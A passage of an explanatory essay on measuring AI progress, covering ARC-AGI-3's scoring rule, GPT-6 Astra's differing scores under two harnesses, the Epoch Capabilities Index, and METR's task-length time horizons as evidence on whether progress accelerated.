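A model that goes from using twice as many moves as a human to using the same number therefore gains 75 points. On a test that counted only completed levels, the same improvement would add nothing. A fast rise on ARC-AGI-3 partly reflects this rule, and its percentages are not comparable with those on the first two versions.

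A score of 100% is also hard to reach. It requires finishing every level of every game in about as few moves as the median for people who finished that level, and that median leaves out everyone who gave up. An ordinary person who tried all the games would probably score well below 100%.

At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, less than six months after ARC-AGI-3's release, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the test with one harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

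The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. After each move, the model keeps only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories to fit into the model's working memory.

The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than the 62.7% it scored with the Standard harness at the maximum reasoning setting. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

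One argument for the Provider Adapter is that people who play these games remember why they made their last move, so taking that memory away from a model makes the comparison with people less fair. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a truly general AI should manage with its own notes, and that a shared interface lets people compare companies' models directly. Both positions are reasonable, but the choice between them changes when AI counts as having reached human level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and AI reached human level in under six months, whereas with the Standard harness, AI had not reached a score of 100%.

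Mixing the two harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with a Standard harness score of 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large rise. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown that retained reasoning and compression also helped Sol. With both, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness.

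The launch score has the same problem. The foundation gave every model a short common prompt and no tools, because it wanted to measure the models rather than the ingenuity of people who write the software around them, known as harnesses. In the foundation's own earlier tests, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games. In another game it scored 0.0% both ways. The 99-point gap at launch was therefore due partly to the software around the model and partly to the model itself.

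### What the series holds fixed

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Infer a rule from example grids | The same, with more complex rules | Work out and win an unexplained game |
| Human results | Two people, 97% and 98% | Average person, 60% | At least two of ten people finished each game |
| Early AI score | 20% (2020) | 3.0% (May 2025) | 0.50% (March 2026) |
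| Human level reached | Late 2024, after about five years | By September 2026, after at most 18 months | September 2026, after under six months, or not yet |
| Score of GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |

All three versions of ARC-AGI have the same designer and follow the same principle, that tasks should be easy for people and hard for AI. They also use hidden tasks and avoid specialist knowledge. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 also have the same format, which makes them the closest match in the series.

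The human baseline changed every time. If the bar is the strictest human result, we can't measure how much the time to reach it shortened between the first two versions. Astra's 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 is just above the better of the two testers, so AI may have needed almost seven years to reach that level. On ARC-AGI-2, the score of 95.0% is still below the 100% that people solved collectively.

Models have also become more familiar with this kind of puzzle. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the code that assigns a number to each colour, but the model still used the correct colours in its reasoning. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar tasks that the hidden ones no longer required much adaptation. To prevent this, it made the 110 private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from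 the 25 public ones.

Competition for high scores has also grown. The 2020 contest offered $20,000 in prizes, and the 2024 contest offered more than $1 million. If extra effort shortened the time it took to reach human level on the later versions, then people really are solving such tests faster, but that is weak evidence that AI in general is progressing faster.

### Putting models and tests on one scale

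The Epoch Capabilities Index builds on the S-shaped curve of Ho and colleagues and does not use how long models take to reach human level. Epoch AI says it fits every model's capability and every test's difficulty and steepness together, using about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, and that most of the models have taken only some of the tests.

Scores from models that took two tests can be used to put both tests on the same scale. Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test and 10% on a new one, and both tests have a steepness of 0.1 on the invented scale used earlier for the gap-and-speed model. By the formula, the model's capability is 22 points above the old test's difficulty and 22 points below the new test's, so the new test is 44 points harder. If a later model scores 50% on the new test, its capability equals that test's difficulty, which is 22 points above the first model's capability,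 and this comparison doesn't require the later model to take the old test.

A chain of such overlaps can connect models that have no test in common, so the index can track progress after old benchmarks hit their ceilings, which a chart of separate lines can't do. However, a single number can't show that a model has improved at mathematics but not at common sense, and Lewis's doubts about the units of such scales apply here too.

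### How much of the shortening could faster progress explain?

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The later rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of a little under 8.

If progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, closing a fixed gap takes 53% as long (1/1.9). An acceleration of this size would therefore nearly halve the time to reach human level on tests where models start equally far below it.

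The fall from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 was larger, from about five years to at most one and a half. A 1.9-fold speedup would explain a fall only to about three years. The last eight months of ARC-AGI-1's five years were already in the faster period, so only the 4.4 years before April 2024 should shrink, to 2.3, and the remaining 0.7 is added back. Dividing all five years by 1.9 would give 2.6 years, but that counts the speedup twice for those eight months.

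Faster progress would thus account for two years of the three-and-a-half-year drop in the time, or 57%. If AI passed the average person on ARC-AGI-2 after only one year, the share would be about half. This is only a rough estimate, because it assumes that the slower rate goes back to 2019 and that the two tests had equal starting gaps in ability.

Several things could explain the rest:

- ARC-AGI-2 may have had a smaller starting gap in ability, even though its starting score was close to zero.
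- The average person's 60% may be an easier bar than the nominal baseline for ARC-AGI-1.
- Developers may have trained models on many similar puzzles by the time ARC-AGI-2 appeared.
- ARC-AGI-2 came out after the breakthrough that solved ARC-AGI-1.

The timing of the breakthrough probably matters a great deal. The best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 20% to about 34% in roughly four years, then to 88% within another year. The foundation credits the late gains to methods that let a system adapt or reason while it works on a task. The slow early years therefore mostly reflect how long researchers took to find those methods. ARC-AGI-2 had no such delay, because reasoning models already existed when it came out. Its eighteen months or less is no clear sign of a further speed-up when compared with the single year of rapid gains on ARC-AGI-1.

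The same calculation gives a strange result for ARC-AGI-3. At 15 points a year, models gain less than 8 index points in six months, compared with about 45 over the whole life of ARC-AGI-1. Either a very small improvement in general ability took models from below 1% to human level, or the index misses much of what ARC-AGI-3 measures. A better harness could explain part of the rise without any gain in capability.

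### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

To measure AI progress, the non-profit METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is only about a month of progress at that pace. Later estimates of the doubling time, from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, are around four months.

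The evidence of acceleration is that the horizon's doubling time fell. A steepening curve on a linear chart isn't evidence, because the horizon would grow by more minutes every year even if its doubling time never changed. If the doubling time changed at the start of 2024, a drop to four months would cut ARC-AGI-1's five years to about 3.3, and a drop to 89 days would cut them to about 2.7. Epoch AI's index gave three years. The two measures were built in different ways but suggest a similar acceleration, and neither acceleration is large enough by itself to explain the fall to eighteen months.

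The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* applies METR's method to the institute's own cybersecurity tasks. The length of tasks that models could handle rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. The institute calls this an upper bound on the doubling time, so progress may have been faster. The task lengths are experts' estimates.

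By 2026 METR's measure had also reached a ceiling. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. It reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The series therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down after the best models passed that length.

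Both measures also depend on which tasks they include. METR's horizon mainly reflects software work, so a model that improved only at programming would raise it. Epoch AI's index covers many more kinds of test, but only those for which enough models have scores. Gains can differ from test to test. In a smaller selection on Epoch AI's website, the best score rose by 20 points on SimpleBench, a common-sense test, and by 33 on Aider Polyglot, a programming test, between October 2024 and September 2025. Epoch AI adds that it wasn't yet tracking tests in robotics or biology, where AI also seemed to have improved.

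### Was progress still accelerating in 2026?

Epoch AI's figures suggest that the pace rose around 2024 and has held roughly steady since. Using data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. That is slightly above the trend, but a difference of a point or two over one year could easily be noise.

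A large new acceleration should have shown up by now if the index works as intended. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Those simulations used a single, abrupt change in pace, though, and real changes may be more gradual.

The case for continuing acceleration rests partly on the length of tasks AI can handle. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic writes that this length doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months over METR's longer record. This is compatible with Epoch AI's figures, because a comparison with the years before 2024 shows a speed-up even if the pace has been constant since. Showing that progress sped up again in 2026 would require comparing 2026 with 2024 and 2025, and METR's tasks are too short for that.

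ARC-AGI-3 is the more direct evidence. ARC Prize describes Astra as "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", and the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on the same harness supports that description for this test. Yet the same model is close to the trend on Epoch AI's index. The index could understate a real jump, since it becomes less sensitive as the best models approach the maximum score on more of its tests. But steady improvement would also produce a jump on one test if the scoring rule gives little credit until a model is nearly as efficient as people.
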